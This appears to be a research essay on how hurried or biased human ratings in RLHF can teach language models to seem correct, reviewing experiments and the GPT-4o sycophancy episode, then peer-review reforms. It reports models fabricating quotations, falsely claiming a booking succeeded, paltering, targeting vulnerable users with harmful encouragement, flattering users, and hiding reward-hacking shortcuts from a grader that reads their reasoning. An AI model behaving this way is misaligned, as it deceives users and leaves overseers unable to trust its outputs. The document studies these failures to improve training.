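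People also tend to reward agreement. Sharma and colleagues (2023), cited by Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, analysed existing preference data and found that answers matching a user's views were more likely to be preferred. Extra time could help a neutral rater discover that the user is mistaken, but it would help less if the rater shares the mistake, because she has no reason to look it up.

An evaluator's scores can be closely tied to a surface feature even without time pressure. In the story study, the researchers also had an AI judge, which isn't short of time, score the same 60 pairs. They had selected it for its agreement with human ratings. Each pair set a story by a reasoning model, which works through a problem before it answers, against one by an ordinary model. The AI judge gave the reasoning model's story the higher total score in 59 pairs, while the students gave such stories only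 55% of their overall votes. The AI judge also tended to rate stories with shorter sentences as more engaging, with a correlation of −0.70 between engagement score and sentence length.

### Raters who contradict themselves

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten raters repeated 75 of their comparisons three days later, without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. A rater who picks her usual favourite 80% of the time, independently on each occasion, would be equally consistent (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). Because judgements of "slightly better" were less stable, the researchers tested their models only on pairs where a rater had called one answer "much better". Developers lose the distinction between "slightly better" and "much better" when they reduce ratings to wins and losses.

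Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that raters' contradictions lean in one direction, so more data would not solve the problem as it would if raters were only guessing. They studied two datasets of scores on a 100-point scale, and counted a rater as inconsistent if she scored two very similar items at least 15 points apart. This happened in 20% of such pairs in PRISM, where people score AI answers, and in 36% in PluriHarms, where people score how harmful a request is. One rater gave the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, but 0 to a similar request worded differently.

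In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6% of requests. A developer who weights all raters equally would therefore get a more permissive standard than the more consistent raters support.

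The scale could explain part of the gap. A rater who gives nearly every dangerous request 100 has much less room to be inconsistent than one who uses the middle of the scale. Guessing can also lower the average, even if no rater favours mild ratings. If careful raters would give a request 80, but a quarter of the scores are random numbers from 0 to 100, the average falls to 72.5. When raters choose between two answers instead, guessing doesn't change which answer ranks higher.

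Random scores fall above the midpoint as often as below it, so with many raters they wouldn't overturn a majority verdict based on the midpoint. But removing any large group of raters, even one chosen at random, would change some close verdicts. The 18.6% therefore probably overstates the effect of shared bias. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

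Ghafouri and colleagues considered whether carelessness caused the contradictions, but these persisted among raters who passed attention checks. The contradictions varied with the wording and topic of the request, while demographic and psychological traits predicted little. The researchers suggest that many people have no settled opinion on such questions and form one from whatever the wording brings to mind. They mention that time pressure encourages snap judgements, but didn't measure it.

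If that explanation is right, giving raters more time won't settle every judgment. After an hour, a rater may still have no stable view on whether a neutral answer about a celebrity is balanced or evasive. But more time to check whether a program works can bring a rater closer to the right answer, because that answer doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

### A hypothesis about strain

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's hypothesis concerns raters who are distressed rather than hurried. They propose that long exposure to disturbing material could make raters prefer answers that acknowledge feelings at once, validate users unconditionally, mirror their emotions and delay practical advice. Raters might already be strained from labelling violent content, or become strained while comparing answers about self-harm or abuse.

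The first route requires the same people to do both jobs. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say workers may rotate between them, but public sources rarely report how many do. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 70% of respondents said their employer had asked them to sign a consent form for sensitive content. Many data workers may therefore see such material, but the figure doesn't show how many also compare answers.

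Shared working conditions would also make a large workforce less informative than it looks. If judgements within each group of n raters have a correlation of ρ, the equivalent number of independent raters is the total divided by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. For example, 1,000 raters in groups of 200 with a correlation of 0.1 are equivalent to about 48 independent raters. The 0.1 is illustrative, since nobody has measured this correlation among RLHF raters. The correlation makes the average preference less certain but doesn't change its expected value.

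Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose several tests. If training makes models warmer in general, their answers should become warmer on every topic. If strained raters are responsible, the increase should appear mainly in answers about distress, loneliness or loss, and raters' preference for unconditional validation should grow with their exposure to disturbing material. Outsiders can test public models to see which topics get warmer answers, but testing whether raters' preferences change requires records that developers and vendors hold. Developers might also make a model more supportive in a crisis on purpose, so finding extra warmth on those topics would be weak evidence that strained raters caused it.

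There is no direct evidence yet that RLHF raters change in this way. The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation. Drift during a work session is another proposed sign of the change, but it could equally come from tiredness or from hurrying to meet a target.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Users rate answers too, usually with a single click. In April 2025, OpenAI added these clicks to the training reward for GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model. OpenAI describes the result in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about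 24 hours.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including the use of memory of earlier conversations, fresher data and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift.

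Even when users' clicks are a useful signal, giving them slightly more weight in the reward can make training favour flattering answers over candid ones. In a made-up example, the primary reward scores a flattering answer 0.5 lower than a candid one, while clicks score it 1 higher. If clicks make up 30% of the total reward, with the primary reward making up the rest, the candid answer wins by 0.05. At 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.1.

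OpenAI's checks before release didn't catch the problem. The model generally did well on standard tests of its behaviour, but none of them specifically tracked sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test, which compares two versions in ordinary use, seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

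The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between answers and patterns of use, so it relied partly on the same kind of approval that the new reward had encouraged. A model that had learned to please users would probably pass. The expert testers may have noticed something because they had spent considerable time with the model, or because they knew in detail how OpenAI wanted it to behave.

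This is one company's account of one update. OpenAI changed several things at once and reports no experiment isolating the effect of the clicks. However, it has access to the training records and little reason to exaggerate its own mistake. The episode is good evidence that optimising for user approval can contribute to sycophancy in a widely used product, but weaker evidence of how much of the change came from that reward.

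Evaluators also face a different kind of time limit, because they may rate an answer before its consequences are known. Someone who asks whether to leave her job can study a reassuring answer all evening and still not know whether it was good advice, which may only become clear months later. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

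### Paid raters and approving users

Developers can use both groups' judgements as a reward, but the groups work under different conditions and probably make different mistakes:

| | Paid rater | User who clicks approval |
|---|---|---|
| Whose question it is | Usually someone else's | Her own |
| Time | Often limited by the employer | Her own choice, perhaps a moment |
| Instructions | Written criteria | Usually none |
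| Main advantage | Less personal stake in the answer | Can sometimes try it out |
| Likely bias | Towards whatever looks good within the time limit | Towards whatever she enjoys or already believes |

Giving paid raters more time or an easier way to check answers could reduce the bias. Users can already take as long as they want, but they have no duty to use that time. They may also still prefer answers that agree with them after reading carefully, much as researchers in an experiment by Goldberg and colleagues gave higher marks to reviews that recommended accepting their papers.

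Users have information that paid raters lack. Someone who asks for a short program can run it and learn more in ten seconds than a rater learns from reading it for three minutes. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret, because a user who believes a convincing wrong answer has as much reason to click it as one who got the right answer. Developers could use thumbs-down clicks to find failures and give thumbs-up clicks little weight in the reward, though this would still miss errors that users never discover.

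## Experiments that train models on imperfect judgements

A bias in people's ratings matters for AI training only if a model learns from it. To test this, researchers have to train a model on flawed judgements, then measure both how good its outputs are and how good they look. Wen and colleagues did this for reading questions and programming, and found that training made wrong outputs more convincing. But critics who reran part of the work with corrected code saw accuracy rise instead.

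### Two tasks and three training rewards

The reading questions came from QuALITY, a dataset of questions about passages that average 5,000 tokens (word fragments). Wen and colleagues gave the model two possible answers, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one, and it had to pick one and argue for it. The programming problems came from APPS, a collection of algorithm puzzles. The model had to write a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed every test.

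Both policies started as small open models with about seven billion parameters. After teaching them to imitate existing arguments and solutions, Wen and colleagues used reinforcement learning with one of three rewards:

- **Task-specific reward (reading).** A reward model learned from people who had judged similar answers and arguments for an earlier study. Those people had instructions to do their best and no time limit.
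- **General reward (reading).** A reward model learned from about 39,000 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter a prompt and vote for one of two models' answers.
- **Two easy tests (programming).** A program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests for the problem.

Wen and colleagues chose the two-test rule after a pilot study in which evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The rule's verdicts correlated at 0.59 with human verdicts, nearly as high as the 0.63 between two evaluators. The correlation between human verdicts and the full set of tests was only 0.49, so people's judgements matched the results of two easy tests more closely than they matched whether the programs were correct.

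For the final evaluation, Wen and colleagues hired 45 readers and 20 engineering and computer science students, and kept 35 readers and 10 students after a practice round. They dropped people who were often wrong, agreed blindly with the model or submitted text that looked like ChatGPT's. Readers had three minutes per question and could see the passage, while students had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Readers earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. These evaluators had more reason to be careful than workers whose pay doesn't depend on their answers.

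### What the evaluators accepted

Each evaluator judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which, and never saw the same question twice. Training made the outputs barely more correct, but evaluators approved of them more often:

| Training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
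| General | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column is the false positive rate. Wen and colleagues calculated it only from problems the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase can't come from the trained model failing on different problems. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse on the trained model's answers than they would have by tossing a coin.

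Evaluators put similar effort into judging the model before and after training. Readers used the full three minutes for both versions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Depending on the reward, 71% to 90% of evaluators made more errors after the model was trained, so a few gullible people don't explain the result. The programming result is the least certain of the three because it comes from ten people and is barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

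Evaluators used nearly all of their time on both tasks, so they might well have caught more errors with a longer limit, but nobody in the study had one.

### How wrong outputs became convincing

On the reading questions, the model invented evidence both before and after training. Before training, the inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant to the answer, but afterwards they fitted the answer better. In one case, the trained model defended a wrong answer about open-access publishing with made-up quotations full of economic statistics, and the evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. The model also picked real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, which could mislead even an evaluator who looked them up.

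Training also removed signs that an answer was wrong. Before training, arguments for a wrong answer often contradicted themselves, for instance by supporting answer A at the start and answer B at the end. A reader can spot this in seconds without opening the passage. After training, the arguments were more consistent and the reasoning errors were subtler, so this quick check caught fewer mistakes.

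The programs changed in similar ways. Before training, the model's wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. After training, some wrong programs passed all three to five of the evaluator's tests, although the model had no access to them. The wrong programs also contained fewer of the mistakes that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. They were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators had to rely on their tests.

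In one example, the starting model's program passed 58.1% of the full set of tests, but its clear structure let the evaluator see that it had missed a condition. The trained model's program passed only 32.6% and was hard to follow. The evaluator accepted it after it passed the three tests she wrote.

Passing simple tests is a real improvement, and training rewarded it. The evaluators wrongly assumed that a program that passed them would also handle the hard cases. As with polish in the two-cue example, training weakened a correlation that people had reason to trust.

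Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs with a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. Probes had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when its input contained a trigger. On the programs in this experiment, the probe did little better than guessing. Methods that detect deliberate sabotage may therefore not help when a model has become misleading by accident.

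### Training on correctness itself

To check whether reinforcement learning makes outputs more persuasive regardless of the reward, Wen and colleagues also trained policies on the true reward, R*. Policies received this reward only for a correct answer or a program that passed every test. On 160 of the original 250 questions for each task, correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The false positive rate increased much less than with the imperfect rewards.

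On the reading questions, evaluators often said they were unsure, because the model had not been rewarded for arguing well. On the programming problems, they became more confident, and their confidence better matched the correctness of the outputs. The imperfect rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, therefore seem to have made wrong outputs convincing.

The programming task gives the study's best evidence that cutting a check short can teach a model to look right. Both rewards run tests on a program, but one stops after the two easiest, much as a person with little time might. However, that reward used the same two tests for every attempt at a problem, which probably made them easier to exploit than the tests of a hurried evaluator, who writes different ones each time.

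### The passage that the reward model never saw

The evidence from the reading questions is weaker. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?*, examined the code and found two problems. First, the reward models scored each argument without seeing the passage. They had no way to tell an invented quotation from a real one, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right. (An appendix by Wen and colleagues lists the reward models' inputs with no passage among them, but the paper doesn't discuss the omission.)

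Second, the policy saw only the beginning of each passage, because the code cut its input to 482 tokens, about a tenth of an average passage. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened passages contained enough information to answer the question, and it judged that they didn't in 86 to 88% of cases. When they repeated the original training, the policy ended up giving the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. A policy that can't determine the right answer can still earn more reward by arguing better.

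Wen and colleagues report that correctness rose when they rewarded only correct answers, so the policy could apparently still learn something. If that run used the same shortened passages, the policy may have picked up hints from the wording of the options.

Chandna and colleagues then reran the reading experiment with the general reward. They gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model, which meant replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can take in much longer texts. They also had the policy reason before answering and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to about 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%.

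So with enough information, training on the same kind of reward made the model right more often. This is a serious objection to the reading results, but it has limits. Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings, because each run took eight expensive processors about three days. They also made several changes at once, and their one attempt to separate them gave a mixed result. When they kept the new model and instructions but shortened the text again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain came from the full passage. However, the reward hacking, by which they mean accuracy falling as the reward rises, did not reappear. In their summary, they attribute the original reward hacking entirely to the missing text, but this run suggests that the older model or its instructions also contributed, unless the difference was chance variation between runs.

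They also had no human evaluators, so their rerun can't show whether the remaining wrong answers became more convincing, which can happen even as accuracy rises. If evaluators had accepted 46.7% of wrong answers before training and 70.2% afterwards, as in the original study, the rise in accuracy from 49% to 72% would still have reduced the share of all answers that were both wrong and accepted from about 24% to 20%. Users would then meet fewer convincing errors, although the errors that remained would be harder to catch.

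The programming experiment had milder problems. Its code cut short about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that is hard to read. Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect, though they didn't rerun the training. They accept the general claim that optimising for human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people, but question how much this study reveals about ordinary RLHF.

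### Whether missing text can stand in for missing time

Wen and colleagues replied that they had withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose. They argued that people with limited time can't check a long text for every answer, so a reward model without the text imitates realistic supervision. They added that the software researchers use for this kind of training commonly shortens long inputs.

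A reward model that can't see the passage is a reasonable imitation of a rater who never opens it, since both judge only the argument. But many hurried raters check something, and even a few checks can change what training rewards. Suppose that an answer with an invented quotation wins 70% of comparisons when the rater doesn't look the quotation up, and 2% when she does. If she looks it up in 20% of comparisons, the answer wins 56% of the time overall and training favours it. If she looks it up in 40%, the answer wins only 43% of the time and training discourages it.

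The reward model also needs the passage to learn from the checks that raters do make. With the passage, it can learn that answers tend to lose when they contain quotations that aren't in the text, and lower the score of every such answer, including those that no rater would have caught. Without the passage, it can't distinguish false quotations from real ones, so it could at most learn to give less credit for quotations in general. In ordinary RLHF, the reward model is given the whole prompt, including any document in it, so withholding the passage exaggerates the harm from hurried ratings.

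Some errors escape almost every hurried rater, such as an accurate quotation that means the opposite in its original context. For these errors, having too little time to read the source text has much the same effect as not having the text, because either way the labels contain hardly any sign of the error for a reward model to learn from.

Shortening the passages given to the policy is harder to justify as a way to simulate a rushed rater, because a rater who has no time to read a document doesn't prevent the model from reading it. In the two-cue example, limited rater time reduces the reward for improving substance, but the policy can still improve it. If the policy lacks the information it needs, improving substance is nearly impossible, whatever the reward.

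The reading results therefore describe an extreme case, in which the reward contains no check against the text and the policy can rarely find the answer. They don't show what three minutes of checking would do, and neither does the rerun with full passages. Neither team varied a time limit. The three-minute limit applied only after training, when evaluators judged the finished outputs, and was the same for both versions of the model.

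The three-minute limit didn't apply to the people whose ratings were used in training, who could take as long as they liked. The task-specific reward came from judges, and the general one came from website users, who Wen and colleagues think often spend only about a minute. The false positive rate rose by 24.1 percentage points with the task-specific reward and 23.5 with the general one. These results don't show that time makes no difference, because neither reward model was given the passage. However carefully a judge had checked an argument, the reward model could learn only from features of the argument itself.

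### Ratings before and after the outcome

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled comparison but varied what evaluators knew instead of how long they had. In their main task, a chatbot helps a customer choose among three products. The customer might need a television with 8K resolution, and only the chatbot can see which products have it. A larger AI model, Llama 3.1 70B, played both the customer and the judge who compared two chatbots' service.

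In one version, the judge gave its preference as soon as the customer had decided. In the other, it first learned whether the purchase met the customer's requirement. The task, the judge and the training method were otherwise the same. Liang and colleagues measured how well the customer did by scoring an unsuitable purchase as −1, no purchase as 0, and a suitable one as the lowest price for a suitable product divided by the price paid.

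When the judge gave its rating immediately, satisfaction rose during training while the customer's score fell below zero, meaning that on average the customer would have done better to buy nothing. The chatbot had learned to claim that products met requirements when they didn't. When the judge learned the outcome before giving its rating, both satisfaction and the customer's score rose.

A test with 200 people gave a similar result:

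| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the chat (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Customer's score (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Right after the chat, people liked the two chatbots almost equally, so a developer who collected only these ratings would have no reason to prefer the honest one. This is good evidence for the later steps in the argument, that a judge's blind spot carries over into the reward and that training then exploits it. But it isn't evidence about the effect of limited time, because the chatbot was the customer's only source of information about the products' features, and extra time would not have told her more about them.

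A second study from the same project, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, looked more closely at what the models trained on immediate ratings had learned. It controlled what the chatbot knew about the cheapest product, then counted how often the chatbot claimed that this product had the feature the customer wanted:

| What the chatbot knew | Claims before training | Claims after training |
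|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Liang and colleagues asked the model about the same facts in multiple-choice form. They concluded that it still had much the same information but had become less likely to report it. The model of You and colleagues predicts such a shift towards appearance when nobody can check.

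Training also made paltering, the use of true statements to mislead, more frequent and more harmful. In a regression on the customer's score, paltering was associated with a loss of 0.49 before training and 0.89 after, overtaking unsupported claims, whose effect stayed between 0.5 and 0.6. If raters with a few minutes tend to verify single statements, they will pass misleading statements that are literally true. These figures are rougher than the counts of false claims about a feature, because an AI judge did the labelling and people agreed poorly with each other about which replies were misleading.

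### Users who can't see the error

*On Targeted Manipulation* was an early warning about the kind of reward that OpenAI later added for GPT-4o. In it, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from simulated users. (Carroll is also one of the three researchers who reanalysed the reading experiment.)

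In one scenario, a user asks the model to book a trip, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Simulated users tended to give a thumbs-down when they heard about the error. Within a few rounds of training, the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of travelling. As with the shopping chatbot, the user couldn't have caught the lie by spending more time judging the reply. She would have had to check with the airline, or wait until she reached the airport.

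In another scenario, which resembled therapy, some users wanted encouragement for harmful behaviour, such as drug use, and rewarded the model for giving it. When only 2% of users were like this, the model learned to recognise and encourage them while still giving everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no increase. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the test scores but didn't reduce the harmful behaviour much. Having an AI judge filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

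The simulation made it easy to target vulnerable users. Williams and colleagues wrote user descriptions implying that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and feedback rules that rewarded harmful advice. Real users give weaker hints and less consistent rewards.

Still, the result suggests that hurried rating could do damage that an average error rate would hide. If raters check short answers properly but skim long ones, a policy could learn to be accurate in short answers and merely convincing in long ones, and its overall error rate might still look acceptable. None of these experiments tested this, but the length of an answer is easier for a policy to detect than a user's gullibility.

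### Training pressure on written reasoning

Training can also teach a model to stop mentioning a fault that it still has. One such fault is taking a shortcut, which means earning the reward without doing the task properly. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which the grader could see the reasoning that the model wrote before its answer. Training therefore shaped the reasoning as well as the answer.

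During training, words about such shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that usually indicate a shortcut became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If those features are a good guide to the number of shortcuts, unmentioned shortcuts increased about fourfold. In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start.

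In this run, training changed the visible sign of a fault more than the fault itself, which supports the third link in the chain. But the run concerns what a grader can see, not how long the grader looks, so it isn't evidence that rushed evaluation has the same effect.

### The missing experiment

The most direct test, which none of these experiments ran, would have the same raters do the same task under several time limits and train a separate policy on the judgements from each. QuALITY would suit this well, because its correct answers are known and its passages take much longer than three minutes to read. Both the policy and the reward model should see the full passage, so that only the raters' time is limited.

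Each rater could judge some pairs of answers in three minutes, some in ten and some in thirty, with the limit assigned at random. Raters should be paid for the full time limit even if they finish early, and the software should record how long they spend.

The experiment should also separate guessing from a shared bias towards polish. Researchers could take the thirty-minute judgements and reverse some of them at random until they are correct only as often as the three-minute ones, then train another policy on these altered labels. The two explanations predict different results:

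| Comparison | If haste only makes raters guess | If haste makes raters favour polish |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness after training on three-minute labels, compared with thirty-minute labels | Lower | Lower |
| Wrong answers that evaluators accept, compared with thirty-minute labels | No more | More |
| Policy trained on the randomly altered labels | Much like the three-minute policy | More accurate and less misleading than the three-minute policy |

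For the second row, a fresh group of evaluators should judge all the policies under the same time limit. Repeating this with a thirty-minute limit would also be useful. If the extra false positives disappear with the longer limit, careful checking after training can still catch the errors that evaluators missed when they labelled the training data in a hurry. If the false positives remain, the policy has learned errors that are hard to find even in thirty minutes.

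The cost is moderate for an AI developer. Wen and colleagues used 8,525 judgements for their task-specific reward model. Collecting that many at each of the three time limits would take about 6,100 hours, or roughly $92,000 at the median wage of $15 an hour in the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity. Collecting 2,000 judgements per limit would cost about $21,500. Researchers would also need several training runs per limit, because a single run can produce a model with a quirk, such as always answering B.

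A cheaper first step would leave out reinforcement learning. Researchers could fit one reward model to the judgements from each time limit, have an untrained policy write many answers to each question, and see which answers each reward model ranks highest. If the three-minute reward model picks more answers that are polished but wrong, the first two links of the chain hold for that task. Based on Shapira and colleagues' result, this would also indicate which way light training would push the policy, though not how far stronger training would push it.

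## Submission limits, lotteries, triage and audits

Journals, conferences and funders that receive more work than they can read have tried to keep judging well by limiting submissions, drawing lots, screening out weak entries early or checking a few items in depth. Each method has a counterpart in training on human feedback, but some carry over much better than others.

### What a developer can do and an editor can't

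Conferences rely partly on authors' concern for their reputations. *Submission policies for ICLR 2027* explains that the conference reveals authors' names on all papers after review, including rejected ones, because people who ask for a reviewer's time should be willing to stand behind their work. A model adapts within one training run and has no reputation to lose, so the threat of exposure doesn't affect its behavior unless developers build a penalty into the reward.

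Unlike a journal, which must decide on every manuscript, a developer can discard the comparisons that raters couldn't check in time. But then the reward model learns nothing about that kind of answer, even though it still has to score such answers during training and users will still ask for them.

Developers can buy careful labels for a sample of answers, and these are more widely useful than an editor's careful check of one paper. A week spent checking a paper produces a verdict on that paper only, but a reward model trained on careful labels also changes its scores for similar answers, including thousands that nobody will read. Developers also don't have to treat answers fairly, so they can spend an hour on one and three minutes on the next. If a funder did that with proposals, applicants would soon complain.

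### Limits on submissions

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, allows each author at most five submissions for 2027. The organisers call this and several other new rules experiments. The committee writes in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* that AI tools let people produce papers on important problems without understanding them, and that too many submissions would make meaningful discussion impossible. The previous two editions each received about 800 papers. The committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 this time, or perhaps many more without new rules, and STOC's public list shows 1,665.

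The limit therefore didn't stop submissions from doubling, although it may have prevented a larger increase. It may have had little effect because few authors submit so many papers. At ICLR 2026, fewer than 0.2% of authors had more than the 20 papers that the conference now allows. The US funder NIH has accepted at most six applications a year from each lead researcher since September 2025, according to Ohio State University's *Annual limit on applications and AI use in grant proposals*. But NIH acknowledged in its Federal Register notice (2025) that researchers who averaged more than six accounted for a relatively low percentage of applications.

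Authors can also get around a submission limit by leaving a name off a paper. Zhong (2026), in *Position: Want Better ML Reviews?*, notes that the most prolific author at ICLR 2025 appeared on 42 submissions, but nobody was first author on more than seven. He suspects that under a strict limit, prolific authors would take their names off minor papers, which their co-authors would still submit. He has no direct evidence for this, but the counts make it plausible.

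ICLR's other new limit covers papers with no author qualified to review for the conference, because this group takes more reviewing than it provides. Such papers made up about 20% of submissions in 2026, and ICLR now allows each author only one. The organisers rejected a quarter of them without review, and reviewers accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with an author on the programme committee. Many were still excellent, however, and the organisers admit that the rule gives qualified reviewers a reason to sell or trade authorship.

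STOC also requires a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author explains the work. *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, welcomes this as a check that at least one author understands the paper and as an obstacle to producing papers from a few prompts. It argues that faking a video of an author would currently cost too much, but that judging papers by their videos could hurt authors who aren't native English speakers.

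The STOC video instructions partly address this worry, because production quality doesn't count and reviewers don't have to watch the videos. But reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. This saves time by judging how well authors present their work, which may not reflect how well they understand it. Watching every video once would take about 690 hours, or seven hours for each of the 99 committee members. According to the STOC call for papers, authors will receive decisions on 1 February 2027, so nobody yet knows whether the rules improved the selection.

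Requiring a video is a useful obstacle because making one takes an author time. Requiring an explanation from a policy would not work the same way, because a policy can write an explanation as easily as an answer, and if raters reward convincing explanations, training will make them more convincing. The limit on submissions is easier to apply to training. The developer orders fewer comparisons and gives raters more time for each, and because nobody submits the comparisons, there are no names to remove.

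### Few careful judgements or many quick ones

Whether a few slow comparisons are better than many quick ones depends on how raters choose when they miss a flaw. Suppose a developer can pay for one hour of rating on a pair in which the plain answer is correct and the polished one is wrong. The hour is enough for either 20 judgements of three minutes each or five of twelve minutes each. Quick raters find the flaw 20% of the time and slow raters 40%. Raters who find it choose the correct answer 95% of the time. Those who miss it choose correctly 50% of the time if they guess, but only 30% of the time if they tend to favour the polished answer.

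This table shows how often a majority vote picks the correct answer, with a coin toss to settle ties:

| Raters who miss the flaw | 1 hour: 20 quick | 1 hour: 5 slow | 10 hours: 200 quick | 10 hours: 50 slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 79% | 81% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| Lean towards polish | 27% | 61% | 2% | 80% |

If raters guess, the choice between quick and slow judgements hardly matters here. As a rough rule, spending four times as long on each judgement is worthwhile if it at least doubles the judgement's lead over 50%, and in this example the lead rises from 9 points to 18. If raters lean towards polish, only 43% of quick judgements are correct, so collecting more of them makes the wrong verdict more likely, whereas collecting more slow judgements helps because 56% of them are correct. A reward model pools judgements from many similar pairs, so the ten-hour columns are closer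 to what happens in training.

The percentages are invented, and no one seems to have published an experiment that spends the same number of human hours each way and trains a policy on each set of labels. The scaling law by Aouad and colleagues supports slower judgements only indirectly, because they tested it only with random errors.

Developers can check for this problem without slowing down all their raters. If they collect a thirty-minute judgement on each of 400 pairs that already have quick ones, they can estimate, to within about five percentage points, how often careful raters prefer the polished answer. This takes 200 hours, or $3,000 at $15 an hour. If the quick judgements favoured the polished answer much more often than the careful ones did, that would show that the quick ones are biased towards polish.

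Cleaning quick labels afterwards is a poor substitute for careful labeling. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, cite estimates that errors affect more than 20% of labels in many preference datasets, and list filtering among the usual remedies. Removing labels that disagree with the general pattern can help when raters guess. But if most raters prefer a polished wrong answer, the filter removes the correct labels because they are in the minority.

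### Lotteries among near-equal proposals

Grant lotteries are based on the observation that reviewers can't reliably rank good proposals. In one 2020 scheme run by Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council (NHMRC), final scores had a standard deviation of 0.48 on a seven-point scale. Each final score was usually the average of four assessors' scores, so one extra point from one assessor raised it by 0.25, about half a standard deviation. That can decide the outcome for a proposal near the funding line, and an assessor might easily give the extra point because a proposal is slightly better written.

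The British Academy, which funds research in the humanities and social sciences, has awarded its small grants partly by lottery since 2022. Its fellows check whether each application meets a quality threshold, and those that do enter a random draw for funding. According to the Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025), about 60% of applicants pass the threshold. In the 2025–26 round, it made 244 awards from over 1,200 applications, a success rate of 19%. If 60% passed again, each applicant in the draw had roughly a one-in-three chance.

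The lottery gives applicants near the threshold less to gain from polishing their proposals, though they still have a reason to do it. When a funder ranks proposals, a small gain in score at the funding line turns a rejection into a grant. In the lottery, a small gain at the threshold gives a proposal only a one-in-three chance of a grant, and further polish doesn't raise that chance.

The British Academy's trial hasn't shown that reviewing improves. The Academy wanted to reduce the burden on assessors, but applications rose from about 600 to over 1,100 in a round, and someone has to check each one against the threshold. The share of applications from researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage rose from 13% to 19%, and their share of awards from 11% to 17%. The Academy values this change, but it doesn't show whether the draw picks better research, and the Academy says it needs more time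 to judge research outcomes. *A year in metascience (2025)*, in which the UK Metascience Unit reports on the government's own simulations and trials, concludes that there isn't enough evidence to call such lotteries a highly effective tool.

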